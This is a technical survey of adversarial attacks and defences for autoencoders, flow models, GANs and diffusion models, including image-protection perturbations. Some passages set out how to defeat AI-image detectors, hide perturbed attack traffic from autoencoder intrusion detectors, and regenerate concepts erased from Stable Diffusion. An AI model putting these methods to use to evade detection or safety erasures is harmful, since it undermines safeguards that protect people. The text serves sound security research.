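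The comparison is also incomplete for NVAE and DiffAE, where the gains were largest. Running their decoders takes a lot of computation, so both GRILL and its competitor, the latent attack, used only the encoder. The multiplier D was therefore presumably the movement of the final code rather than of the picture. Nobody checked whether an output attack would have matched GRILL on these models.

In other tests, the standard attacks' gradients stayed close to zero throughout the search, while GRILL's were larger and more widely spread. The larger size is weak evidence, since multiplying one distance by a sum of many others makes the gradient larger whatever its direction. Size also matters less than it seems because the attacks used Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient entry by a running average of its recent size, so a gradient that is uniformly a hundred times smaller usually produces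 almost the same step. Shrinkage is harmful mainly when it affects some directions much more than others, as in the example with a and b.

A more direct test varied the share of layer boundaries that GRILL used on NVAE. Raising it from 30% to 100% steadily increased the damage. The extra boundaries added almost no computation, because the attack reuses signals that the network computes anyway. On NVAE and DiffAE, GRILL needed the same number of arithmetic operations per step as the latent attack.

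The advantage also depends on the budget. The example pictures use small perturbations, and Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues note that standard attacks do comparable damage at larger budgets. Even the smallest budget in the table for DiffAE, 0.21, is more than six times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

GRILL needs white-box access and a continuous latent space, so it does not directly apply to models that replace each code with the nearest entry in a fixed list. The GRILL paper also tests the attack on two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

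### A defence that resamples the latent code

Kuzina and colleagues proposed a defence in 2022 that leaves the trained model unchanged and corrects the code before decoding. They hypothesise that an attack moves the code to a place that is improbable given the image. The decoder and the prior define the true posterior, in which the probability of a code z given an image x is proportional to p(x|z)p(z). The encoder only approximates this posterior, and an attack on the encoder exploits errors in the approximation. But the perturbed image x′ still looks much like the original, so its true posterior may have changed little.

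The defence draws a code from this posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows gradients but adds random motion:

1. Start from the code z that the encoder gives for the received image x′.
2. Define an energy U(z) = −log p(x′|z) − log p(z). It is low where the code is plausible and decodes to something close to x′.
3. Give the code a random push and simulate its motion in small steps, like a ball rolling without friction over a landscape whose height is U.
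4. Add the energy of motion to U, and compare this total before and after. Accept the new code if the total has fallen or stayed the same, and otherwise with probability exp(−increase).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, between 500 and 2,000 times in the main tests, and decode the final code.

They also proved a bound on how far the corrected codes for x′ can differ from the encoder's codes for the original x. The measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The bound adds three terms:

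- the distance between the sampler's codes and the true posterior of x′, which more sampling reduces
- √(½ KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))), which depends on how well the encoder approximates the true posterior of the original
- a remainder that vanishes as the perturbation shrinks to zero

More sampling does not reduce the encoder's approximation error. Since a total variation distance never exceeds 1, the bound is uninformative once the KL divergence in the second term reaches 2. The proof also covers only very small perturbations, so it explains why the defence might work but does not guarantee any level of protection.

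The table gives results without and with the defence when the attacker did not know about it. The similarity scores compare reconstructions of the original and perturbed images after an attack on the encoder. The classifier scores come from a separate attack on a linear classifier that takes the latent code as input. Colour MNIST is MNIST with coloured digits.

| Dataset | Similarity, budget 0.2 | Classifier score, no attack | Classifier score, budget 0.2 |
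|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.36 → 0.76 | 0.90 → 0.76 | 0.05 → 0.19 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.78 → 0.56 | 0.01 → 0.13 |
| Colour MNIST (digit) | 0.19 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 0.42 | 0.02 → 0.11 |

The defence protected reconstructions well on two of the three datasets but did little for classification. Kuzina and colleagues write that it does not reduce performance on unattacked images. This holds for reconstruction, where the error on MNIST fell from 579 to 478, but the classifier scores dropped on all three datasets. The scores may have dropped because they trained the classifier on the encoder's mean codes, whereas the sampler produces codes with a different distribution.

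Sampling also takes time. With 500 steps, an MNIST digit took 0.05 seconds instead of 0.0001, and a face on NVAE took 32 seconds instead of 0.4. On MNIST and Colour MNIST, using more than 100 steps brought no further improvement.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

A defence may fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Kuzina and colleagues built such an attack by including the sampler in the objective and maximising the squared distance between the corrected codes, with budgets from 0 to 1. The reconstructions stayed about as similar to each other as the original and perturbed inputs were, so the attack caused almost no damage beyond the change to the input. At large budgets it began to change the digit itself, for example turning a 4 into a 0 or a 9, and the decoder reproduced the new digit.

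They concluded that the defence is much harder to attack when the attacker knows about it than when the attacker ignores it. This result is suspicious, because an attacker who knows about the defence can always use the perturbation found by ignoring it. An adaptive search that does worse has therefore missed stronger perturbations. The sampler runs a new random chain at every gradient step, and the researchers note that this variation makes the perturbation harder to learn. The objective they describe does not average the gradient over several chains. They left stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

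Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues later ran universal adaptive attacks on the same defence. For each model, they took the strongest standard attack and the best version of GRILL from the undefended tests and optimised both with the defence running. GRILL did up to 102% more damage than the standard attack on NVAE, 78% more on the β-VAE, 35% more on the TC-VAE and 15% more on DiffAE. It did no more damage than the standard attack on the masked autoencoder. They considered the defence less effective on that model because its latent codes are not random.

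The defence still lowered the damage from every attack, but it weakened the standard attack most, which makes GRILL's percentage gains larger. For example, if the damage from the standard attack falls from 10 to 2 and GRILL's from 11 to 4, GRILL's advantage rises from 10% to 100% although both attacks have become much weaker. The results show that a standard adaptive attack can understate the remaining risk by about half, as it did on NVAE. They do not show how much the earlier MNIST tests overstated the protection, because the models and datasets differ. The researchers also chose the version of each attack by its success without the defence, so another version might do more damage with the defence running.

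### Detectors of AI-made images

Some detectors of AI-generated images use reconstruction error. A latent diffusion model's autoencoder can usually reconstruct the model's own images more accurately than photographs, because its decoder produced them. A detector can run an image through the autoencoder and classify it as AI-generated if the error is low. This method needs no training, and it can cover several generators by taking the lowest error across their autoencoders.

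Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked three detectors of this kind:

- AEROBLADE uses the LPIPS distance between the picture and its reconstruction.
- HFI subtracts the LPIPS error of a blurred copy, so that fine detail counts for more.
- RDD also compares the picture with a rotated copy, since rotation makes AI-made pictures harder to rebuild but hardly affects photographs.

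To make a fake pass as a photograph, the attacker has to raise the reconstruction error. The detector compares the perturbed picture with that picture's reconstruction, so the autoencoder's exact training loss is the right attack objective here. In the two-pixel linear autoencoder described earlier, a step that increased this loss more than doubled the error while leaving the output unchanged, so it would deceive a detector but be useless for damaging a reconstruction.

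Demchenko and colleagues used two objectives. The pixel-space attack maximises LPIPS(x + δ, R(x + δ)), the perceptual distance between the perturbed picture and its reconstruction. The latent-space attack is the untargeted latent attack with L2 distance, which they chose because they reasoned that an unusual code is harder to decode accurately. Both attacks took 20 steps of projected gradient descent from a random start, with L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 10/255. The test set contained 300 AI-made pictures from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 100 photographs. They perturbed only the AI-made pictures.

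The detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random AI-made picture as more suspicious than a random photograph. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. With budgets of 3/255 or 4/255, all three detectors generally fell to 0.5 or below. The pixel-space attack was more effective than the latent-space attack at the same budget. Under the latent-space attack, HFI with the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder levelled off at about 0.4. RDD was slightly more robust than the other two detectors.

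At 3/255, the pixel-space attack also changed the pictures more. In a test on Midjourney pictures, it produced an LPIPS distance of about 0.38 between the original and perturbed versions, compared with 0.24 for the latent-space attack, although both had a structural similarity of about 0.96. No people judged whether the changes were visible.

The attacks transferred between autoencoders, so an attacker does not need to know which ones the detector uses. The pixel-space attack was weaker when mean squared error replaced LPIPS as the distance, but it still worked in most configurations. JPEG compression at quality 90 helped the detectors slightly by disturbing the perturbation, but stronger compression made detection worse.

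Demchenko and colleagues tested an existing, optional score in RDD as a possible defence. The score measures how accurately the diffusion model can process the picture's latent code. On 100 Midjourney pictures, it was no better than guessing when perturbations were small, but it improved as they grew, because stronger perturbations moved the pictures away from what the diffusion model had learned. Adding it to the main score restored a good part of the detection under the latent-space attack, but much less under the pixel-space attack. The attacks did not target this score, so the test does not show how well it would work against an attacker who included it in the objective.

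A defender might also flag pictures with unusually high error, since an AUROC far below 0.5 means that most perturbed fakes have larger errors than photographs. However, an attacker could stop the perturbation once the error reaches the level typical of photographs.

### Anomaly detectors

Autoencoder-based anomaly detectors are trained only on normal data and flag inputs with high reconstruction error. An attacker who wants to hide an anomaly therefore has to lower its error, while one who wants to cause false alarms has to raise the error on normal data.

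In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) did both at once. They trained an autoencoder on one class of images, such as the digit 8, and treated all other classes as anomalies. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the ten choices of normal class, for L∞ budgets of 25/255 on MNIST, 16/255 on Fashion MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
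|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.892 | 0.550 |
| Lower the error of anomalies | 0.939 | 0.788 | 0.332 |
| Raise the error of normal images | 0.167 | 0.284 | 0.111 |
| Both | 0.051 | 0.088 | 0.034 |
| Both, with error measured against the original image | 0.106 | 0.180 | 0.070 |

On MNIST, the attacks caused false alarms but had little success hiding anomalies. This is plausibly because an attacker can raise the reconstruction error by changing either the image or its reconstruction, but can lower it only by bringing the two closer together with a small perturbation. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the detector was only slightly better than guessing even before the attack. The last row confirms that the attack objective should match the detector's own calculation, which uses the perturbed image as the reference.

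The weak result for hidden anomalies applies only to small changes to a given picture. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) points out that an autoencoder may accurately reconstruct inputs far from all its training data. For example, the two-pixel linear autoencoder returns (60, 80) with no error, even if every training example had values between 0 and 1. An attacker who can choose the anomaly freely may therefore find one that needs no perturbation.

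As a defence, Lo and colleagues restricted the latent code to a few patterns learned from normal data, so that the decoder turns every input into a normal-looking image. If the normal class is the digit 8, for example, a 3 also comes back as an 8 and gives a large error. On MNIST, this defence together with adversarial training raised the AUROC under the combined attack from 0.051 to 0.706, compared with 0.357 for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-10 the defended model reached only 0.246, so the attack still reversed most of its rankings.

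The researchers also tried two adaptive attacks, which added terms aimed at the restricted code. Both were weaker than the original attack. This is better evidence than a test with no adaptive attack, but it covers only two ways an attacker could use knowledge of the defence.

In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) studied hidden anomalies in network traffic. An existing attack called PANDA writes the properties of 235 packets as rows of bits in a 235-by-235 image. An autoencoder trained on harmless traffic serves as the detector. PANDA applies the fast gradient sign method only to the 32 columns that encode the time between packets, leaving addresses, ports and packet lengths unchanged.

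They proposed two countermeasures. One raises an alarm when the timing columns account for more than 16% of the reconstruction error. The other uses a separate small autoencoder trained only on the timing bits. On traffic from several household devices, the error-share method caught 99.7% of 39,058 perturbed samples and raised 2 false alarms on the same number of clean ones. The timing autoencoder caught 98.6% of 1,342 perturbed samples, with 1 false alarm.

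Some results were worse than the averages. For one smart light bulb, the error-share method caught only 28% of perturbed port scans and 24% of perturbed service-detection probes. The attacker also knew nothing about either countermeasure, and both rely on the attacker changing only packet timing. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker could change other fields or optimise directly against the countermeasures.

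They also found that the attack lost most of its effect when converted into real traffic. Saved packet times must be whole microseconds and cannot run backwards, and after this rounding the reconstruction error was almost the same as for the unmodified malicious traffic. They tested the error-share method on the arrays in memory, before rounding, so the attacker could not have sent those perturbations in that form. They tested the timing autoencoder on saved packets, whose perturbations no longer did much to hide the attack from the original detector.

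## Experiments on flow models and image generators

A flow model is invertible, so running it forwards and then backwards returns the original image. An attacker therefore can't damage the reconstruction and instead targets the likelihood, a number that measures how typical an image is of the training data. Some detectors use likelihood the way others use reconstruction error. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses a flow to flag medical images with unusual features, and *FlowGuard* (2026) uses one to flag queries meant to copy a network intrusion detector. With a basic GAN, the attacker instead chooses the random vector that the model turns into an image.

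### The likelihood as an attack objective

If f is the flow that turns an image into its code, an attacker who wants a normal image to look abnormal solves

maximise −log p(f(x + δ)) − log |det(∂f/∂x)| subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

with the determinant evaluated at x + δ. This is the flow's training cost, unchanged. The same approach worked badly for damaging an autoencoder's output, but here the cost is exactly the number that a detector reads. When p(z) is a standard Gaussian, the first term is ½‖f(x + δ)‖² plus a constant. The attacker can therefore push the code away from zero or move the image to a point where f stretches volume less. Minimising the same expression makes an abnormal image look normal.

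Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, first solved the problem for a linear flow, which produces Gaussian data with mean μ and covariance matrix K. The log-likelihood is then a constant minus ½(x − μ)ᵀK⁻¹(x − μ). Let λᵢ be the variance of the data along its i-th principal direction. The best perturbation under an L2 budget has the component

δᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / (κλᵢ − 1)

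in that direction, where the constant κ sets the total length to ε. Every component moves away from the mean, and those with the least variance move by the largest proportion. If x is exactly at the mean, the whole budget goes into the direction of least variance, and the log-likelihood falls by ε²/(2λ), where λ is that variance. With variances of 4 and 0.01 and a budget of 0.1, the fall is 0.5 along the narrow direction and only 0.00125 along the wide one. The flow has to turn both directions into noise of variance 1, so it halves distances along the wide direction and multiplies them by 10 along the narrow one. A good fit to the data therefore makes the model sensitive.

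They also analysed adversarial training for data with equal variance in all directions. Each round leaves the model's mean in place and multiplies its variance by a factor 1 + α. For 100 dimensions, unit variance and a budget of 1, α is about 0.21, and their formulas give these averages in natural-log units:

| Rounds of adversarial training | Fall in log-likelihood under attack | Cost in log-likelihood on clean data |
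|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.7 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 53 |

The formulas keep α constant from round to round, which would require the budget to grow with the variance. Adversarial training fails completely against a universal perturbation in this model. Adding the same vector to every input only shifts the data, so retraining moves the model's mean by that vector, and adding the vector again does as much damage as before.

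Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Example Does Good* that this analysis covers only flows and assumes normally distributed data. They then attack diffusion models through a bound on the likelihood. Their objection applies to the theorems but not to the experiments on trained networks, which don't assume normally distributed data.

### Tests on deep flows

Pope and colleagues attacked the deep flow models GLOW and RealNVP using projected gradient descent with an L∞ budget, apparently on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of CIFAR-10 test images under GLOW in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values in the image. Hybrid training uses equal numbers of clean and perturbed images.

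| Training | No attack | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
| Hybrid | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Adversarial | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |

Even the smallest attack raises the score from 3.4 to 6.3 bits per dimension. Since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, this lowers the image's probability density by a factor of about 2 to the power 8,900. The average of 2 million is less informative because a few images with enormous scores probably dominate it. At the same budget, the score of a frog picture that Pope and colleagues show rose only from 1.6 to 150. On photographs of bedrooms, the average score for GLOW at budget 8 was 27.

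Hybrid training kept most of the model's accuracy on clean images and removed the extreme scores. But an attack with a budget of 1 still raised the average score from 3.6 to 4.7, which could affect a detector with a tight threshold. The attacks may also have been too short. On RealNVP models trained without a defence, the score for celebrity faces rose from 2.9 to 14.3 after 10 steps and to 24.9 after 50. The defended models were trained against 10-step attacks, and the published results do not show how well they resist longer ones.

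Attacks can also raise the likelihood. A perturbation of at most 8 brought an image of random pixels to a score of 4.2, not far from the 3.4 of ordinary test images. The averages for the defended models cover only attacks that lower the likelihood, so they don't show whether noise could still pass as normal for those models.

The follow-up *Multi-Scale Architectures Matter* (2022) attacks flows used for lossless compression. These flows have several stages, each with its own likelihood term, and the attack gives more weight to the gradients of the vulnerable stages. An ideal compressor uses about as many bits for an image as the image's negative log-likelihood, so a lower likelihood means a larger file. At 14 bits per dimension, the file would be larger than the uncompressed image, which uses 8.

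A likelihood-based detector can also fail without an attacker. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, report that a flow trained on pictures of clothing gives handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. They found that flows learn the relations between neighbouring pixels more than the content of the picture. The problem persists in newer models. Cao, Lu and Svendsen (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found it in flows for speech synthesis. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that diffusion models give the highest likelihood to blurry or cartoon-like images. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) improves detection by increasing the entropy of unfamiliar inputs, and confirms the effect on ten pairs of datasets.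 It addresses natural errors and does not test the method against an attacker.

### Searching for a generator's input vector

In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) imagine a website that takes a vector from the user, checks that it looks random, and generates a picture from it. An attacker who has the generator's weights looks for a vector that produces an offensive picture, which the site may then store and show to others.

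There is no original image to stay close to, so a perturbation budget makes no sense. The attacker instead starts from a random vector z and follows the gradient to

minimise Δ(G(z), xₜ) + Σ ωₖ(mₖ(z) − Mₖ)²

Here G is the generator and xₜ the target picture. The moment mₖ(z) is the average of the k-th powers of the entries of z, and Mₖ is its expected value for a random draw. For a standard Gaussian, M₁ to M₄ are 0, 1, 0 and 3. The weights ωₖ set how strongly the penalty keeps z similar to a random draw.

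Pasquini and colleagues trained generators on CIFAR-10, SVHN or MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds. They tried to make each one produce 128 pictures of other things, such as shoes, faces and handwritten characters from many alphabets. With a latent vector of 512 numbers, the typical error per pixel value was about 0.06 for the CIFAR-10 generator, 0.10 for SVHN and 0.21 for the coloured digits, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last error was too large to count as a success. Shrinking the latent vector to 100 numbers raised the CIFAR-10 error to 0.10. Fixing the class of object the generator should draw raised the error but did not stop the attack.

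They attribute the failure on coloured digits to the low variety of the training images. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three datasets. Variety alone cannot explain why some GANs with a residual network design resisted this search even when trained on CIFAR-10.

Between 99% and 100% of the vectors passed the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the distribution of a vector's entries with the expected distribution. At the 5% level used, about 6 of 128 truly random vectors should fail, and the chance that all 128 pass is about 0.1%. A site that received many vectors from one attacker could therefore notice that they pass too often. The test also ignores the order of the entries, and shuffling them usually changes the picture, so the attacker keeps a great deal of freedom. Pasquini and colleagues note that a stronger defender could check the generated picture instead.

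An attacker can also slightly change an existing latent code before an autoencoder decodes it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* tests this with projected gradient descent on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CelebA. With a budget of 1, equal to the standard deviation of the latent prior, the attack made MNIST reconstructions almost entirely black. Deterministic autoencoders were slightly more robust than variational ones, with LPIPS-based area scores of 0.049 and 0.043 respectively on MNIST, but the difference almost vanished on CelebA.

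Heavier total-correlation penalties made the decoder easier to attack, although Willetts and colleagues had found that such penalties protect against perturbed images. The two results are compatible because a perturbed image has to pass through the encoder first, and a penalty can make the encoder more stable while leaving the decoder sensitive. But the search was crude, taking ten steps of size 1, so a single step could use up the largest MNIST budget. Small differences between models may therefore be due as much to the search as to the models.

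The study also tested adversarial training on codes perturbed by up to 0.05. It helped against attacks of about that size, but under larger attacks the defended model had lower structural similarity than the ordinary one.

### Large changes that leave the output the same

An attacker can also search for a large change to the input that should alter the model's output but leaves it the same. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) introduced this attack for classifiers and took the name from statistics. The usual attack, in which the output changes when it should stay the same, is called Type II.

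Sun, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, applied it to variational autoencoders with the objective

minimise ‖R(x′) − x‖ − λ‖x′ − x‖

The attacker keeps the reconstruction of x′ close to the original image x while pushing x′ away from x. The result can be a picture of noise that the autoencoder reconstructs as a clean digit 1. The table gives the average root-mean-square differences per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

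| Dataset | Between the inputs | Between the reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.611 | 0.059 |
| SVHN | 0.270 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | 0.308 | 0.029 |

On CelebA, two face-recognition programs classified the reconstructions as the same person. Searching over latent codes and decoding them into inputs gave more natural-looking images than noise. On MNIST, however, the inputs then differed by only 0.213 and the reconstructions by 0.095.

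Sun and colleagues attribute the effect to features that the model leaves out. These are directions in the input space that don't affect the encoder's output, as in the two-pixel autoencoder described earlier, and the attacker follows them as they change from point to point. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) makes a similar point about classifiers, using an invertible network to alter an image while keeping the final classifier's input fixed.

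A flow gives different images different codes, so every change to an image changes its code. But the likelihood is a single number, so very different images can have the same likelihood. The noise image with a normal score is close to a Type I attack on the likelihood.

Defences against small perturbations can make this problem worse. If a β-VAE's penalty is so heavy that its output hardly depends on the input, almost any image is a Type I example. The practical danger depends on whether the system compares the input with its reconstruction. A detector that uses reconstruction error would flag the noise picture because the two differ so much, but a system that uses only the latent code or the reconstruction would not detect it.

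Sun and colleagues also attacked StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces, by changing an intermediate latent vector while keeping the face the same. This evidence is weaker because they measured the change relative to each entry's original value. Moving an entry from 0.001 to 0.003 therefore counts as a 200% change, even if there is no reason to expect it to affect the face.

### From small generators to text-to-image models

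These attacks require gradients and, in most cases, the model's weights. Most were tested on small images, and the GANs generated each image in a single pass. A text-to-image diffusion model also takes a prompt and runs its network many times, so a search that succeeds on a small GAN may not work on a diffusion model.

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) looks for starting noise that makes a model leave out the object named in the prompt, using image classifiers to score the object's absence. A plain gradient search mostly failed because the gradient faded as it passed back through the denoising steps. The paper's method, SAGE, therefore mixes the perturbation into an intermediate step with a weight of 0.1, which gives the gradient a shorter path, and removes this connection before generating the final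 picture.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, human judges confirmed failures in 80.7% of SAGE's searches, compared with 12.5% for projected gradient descent. The classifiers overstated SAGE's success rate by counting every search as a success. Statistical tests marked 12.7% of SAGE's noise vectors as unlikely random draws, compared with 75.0% for projected gradient descent. Some failures also occurred without an attack. For five object categories that the search had identified as fragile, GLIDE, an early diffusion model, produced irrelevant pictures from 50.5% of random noise vectors, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 did so for 2.7%.

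In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) studied versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which developers had tried to erase a concept, such as nudity or Van Gogh's style. They took a picture of the erased concept and ran the diffusion process backwards to find noise that would regenerate it. This worked for all nine erasure methods they tested, with a typical error of roughly 0.06 or less per pixel value. The noise was often about as likely as noise recovered from ordinary photographs.

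Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the information about the concept persists. Reproducing a picture is weak evidence of this, because the generators of Pasquini and colleagues reproduced shoes and handwritten characters that were absent from their training data. The starting noise has 16,384 numbers and can carry much of the picture. The attacker must also have the picture beforehand and be able to set the noise, which a service that accepts only prompts does not allow.

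Several recent papers use a generator to attack another model. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) optimises a diffusion model's starting noise to fool a classifier, changing each entry by at most 0.1, and uses shortcuts to reduce the computation needed for gradients through sampling. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) searches for noise that produces images a detector fails to recognise as AI-made. The search succeeded within 50 steps from 164 of 200 random starting points. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) optimises codes in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder so that the decoded images fool classifiers.

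## Experiments that maximise the training loss of diffusion models

A diffusion model can imitate a painter's style after training on a few paintings, or change a stranger's photo to match a written request. To prevent this, the owner of a picture can add a protective perturbation before publishing it. The owner acts as the attacker, using the model's gradients to compute a perturbation that spoils the result for anyone who later gives the picture to the model.

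The most direct attack objective is the denoising loss, the squared error of the model's noise prediction. Liang and colleagues used it in AdvDM (2023), an attack meant to protect paintings.

### From an improbable picture to the denoising loss

AdvDM has the same goal as the attacks on flow models, to make the picture improbable under the model:

minimise p(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A flow computes p(x) exactly, but a diffusion model cannot. Its probability for a picture x₀ is a sum over every sequence of noisy pictures x₁ to x_T that could lead to it:

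p(x₀) = ∫ p(x₀, x₁, …, x_T) dx₁ … dx_T

Liang and colleagues replace this integral in three steps:

1. Draw noisy versions of the picture at random from the noising process q, instead of covering all of them.
2. Average −log [p(x₀, …, x_T) / q(x₁, …, x_T | x₀)] over these draws. This average is the variational bound, the diffusion model's counterpart of the negative ELBO, and it is never smaller than −log p(x₀).
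3. Use the denoising loss, a reweighted form of this bound, as the quantity to raise.

For a latent diffusion model, the attack objective becomes

maximise E[‖n − n̂(zₜ, t)‖²], where zₜ = √ᾱₜ · enc(x + δ) + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n

Training lowers an upper bound on −log p(x), but an attack that raises this bound does not necessarily raise −log p(x) itself. If −log p(x) is 100 and the bound is 105, an attack that raises the bound to 120 may raise −log p(x) to 118 or leave it at 100. The derivation therefore gives a reason to maximise the loss but does not prove that doing so makes a picture improbable. Liang and colleagues judged the attack by its effect on generated pictures.

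### The AdvDM algorithm

Starting from the original picture, each step of AdvDM works as follows:

1. Encode the current picture.
2. Draw a random time t and random noise n, and mix the noise into the code to get zₜ.
3. Run the denoiser once and compute the squared error of its prediction.
4. Send the gradient back through the denoiser and the encoder to the pixels, and change each pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
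5. Clip the total change to the budget.

The main experiments used 40 steps of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255. Each step uses a single random draw, so the randomness averages out only over the whole run. The sign function discards the size of each gradient, so the result depends more on how often each sign occurs than on the average gradient. For example, if the gradient for one pixel value is +1 in three quarters of the draws and −5 in the rest, its average is −0.5. Lowering the pixel value would therefore raise the average loss, but three quarters of the steps raise the pixel value.

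### Results against textual inversion

The main test used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" from a few pictures so that a user can put their subject or style into a prompt. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the vector for that word to lower the denoising loss on the pictures. AdvDM raises this same loss before the imitator tries to lower it.

Two scores compare the generated pictures with real ones. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the means and covariances of features that an image classifier computes from each set, and it grows as the sets become less alike. Precision is the share of generated pictures whose features lie close to those of real pictures. A successful protection raises FID and lowers precision.

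Liang and colleagues took 1,000 photos each of cats, sheep and airplanes, learned one word from every five photos, and generated 50 pictures per word. For airplanes, AdvDM raised FID from 39 to 170. A smaller test on 100 airplane photos compared AdvDM with other perturbations under the same budget.

| Perturbation | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 0.547 |
| Attack on an image classifier | 57 | 0.306 |
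| Denoising loss without repeated sampling | 164 | 0.042 |
| Untargeted latent attack on the encoder | 175 | 0.023 |
| AdvDM | 186 | 0.037 |

The latent attack ignores the denoiser, but it came close to AdvDM on FID and beat it on precision. Differences this small may be due to chance, since Liang and colleagues report two values for the precision of unprotected photos in this setting, 0.547 and 0.659. The table supports the claim that AdvDM works much better than an attack on a classifier, but it is weak evidence that the denoising loss is a better objective than the latent code.

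More steps made the attack stronger but slower. FID was 123 with 10 steps (1.8 seconds per image), 186 with 40 steps (6.3 seconds) and 212 with 1,000 steps (167 seconds). A perturbation budget of 2/255 barely changed FID but more than halved precision, and a budget of 4/255 raised FID to 117.

For style transfer and image-to-image synthesis, Liang and colleagues judged the results by eye. They learned the styles of ten artists from 20 paintings each, and found that pictures generated from the protected paintings had a clearly different style. They also gave protected photos to Stable Diffusion with a prompt, and the results looked unrealistic. On scenario.gg, a commercial service whose model they could not access, the perturbations still added chaotic textures, but the effect was weaker.

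### Attacking the encoder or the whole edit

PhotoGuard protects photos from editing without using the denoising loss. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, choose a target picture x*, such as a plain grey one, and offer two attacks. The cheaper one is the targeted latent attack with a hard budget:

minimise ‖enc(x + δ) − enc(x*)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

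The costlier one is a targeted output attack on the whole editing process f, from encoding the photo through all the denoising steps to decoding the result:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − x*‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The prompt can still influence the edit after the encoder attack. In one example, a user asks the model to turn a photo of two men at a tennis match into a wedding picture. The edit still showed two men in wedding suits after the encoder attack, though with visible flaws, but the suits were gone after the attack on the whole process. Computing the gradient through every denoising step required more than 40 gigabytes of graphics memory, so Salman and colleagues computed it through only a few steps.

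"Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing" compared edits of protected and unprotected photos in 60 cases, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 200 attack steps. FID between the two sets of edits was 83 for random noise, 131 for the encoder attack and 168 for the attack on the whole diffusion process. Structural similarity was 0.75 for random noise, 0.58 for the encoder attack and 0.50 for the attack on the whole process.

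For each photo, they searched for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the original, then reused it for the protected version. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but a real user could try other seeds until one worked. The scores measure only how much the edit changed, not whether it got worse. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) criticises such comparisons in general and proposes counting an edit as stopped only if the result contradicts the prompt or has flaws the prompt did not ask for.

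### Mist: both objectives at once

Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, wanted one perturbation that would work against several kinds of imitation. They combined the denoising loss with PhotoGuard's encoder objective:

maximise w · E[‖n − n̂(zₜ, t)‖²] − ‖enc(x + δ) − enc(x*)‖

The tests used Van Gogh paintings, with 100 attack steps of size 1/255 and a perturbation budget of 17/255. The imitator used either textual inversion or DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model's own weights on a few pictures.

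| Objective | Textual inversion: FID | Textual inversion: precision | DreamBooth: FID | DreamBooth: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 238 | 0.90 | 274 | 0.88 |
| Encoder only | 419 | 0.04 | 393 | 0.26 |
| Combined, w = 1,000 | 454 | 0.02 | 429 | 0.04 |
| Combined, w = 10,000 | 371 | 0.22 | 445 | 0.10 |
| Combined, w = 100,000 | 416 | 0.04 | 357 | 0.26 |
| Denoising loss only | 466 | 0.02 | 376 | 0.38 |

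The denoising loss worked best against textual inversion, where the imitator uses the same weights that the owner attacked. DreamBooth changes the denoiser but normally not the encoder, which would explain why the encoder objective worked better there. Two of the combined objectives beat both single objectives against DreamBooth.

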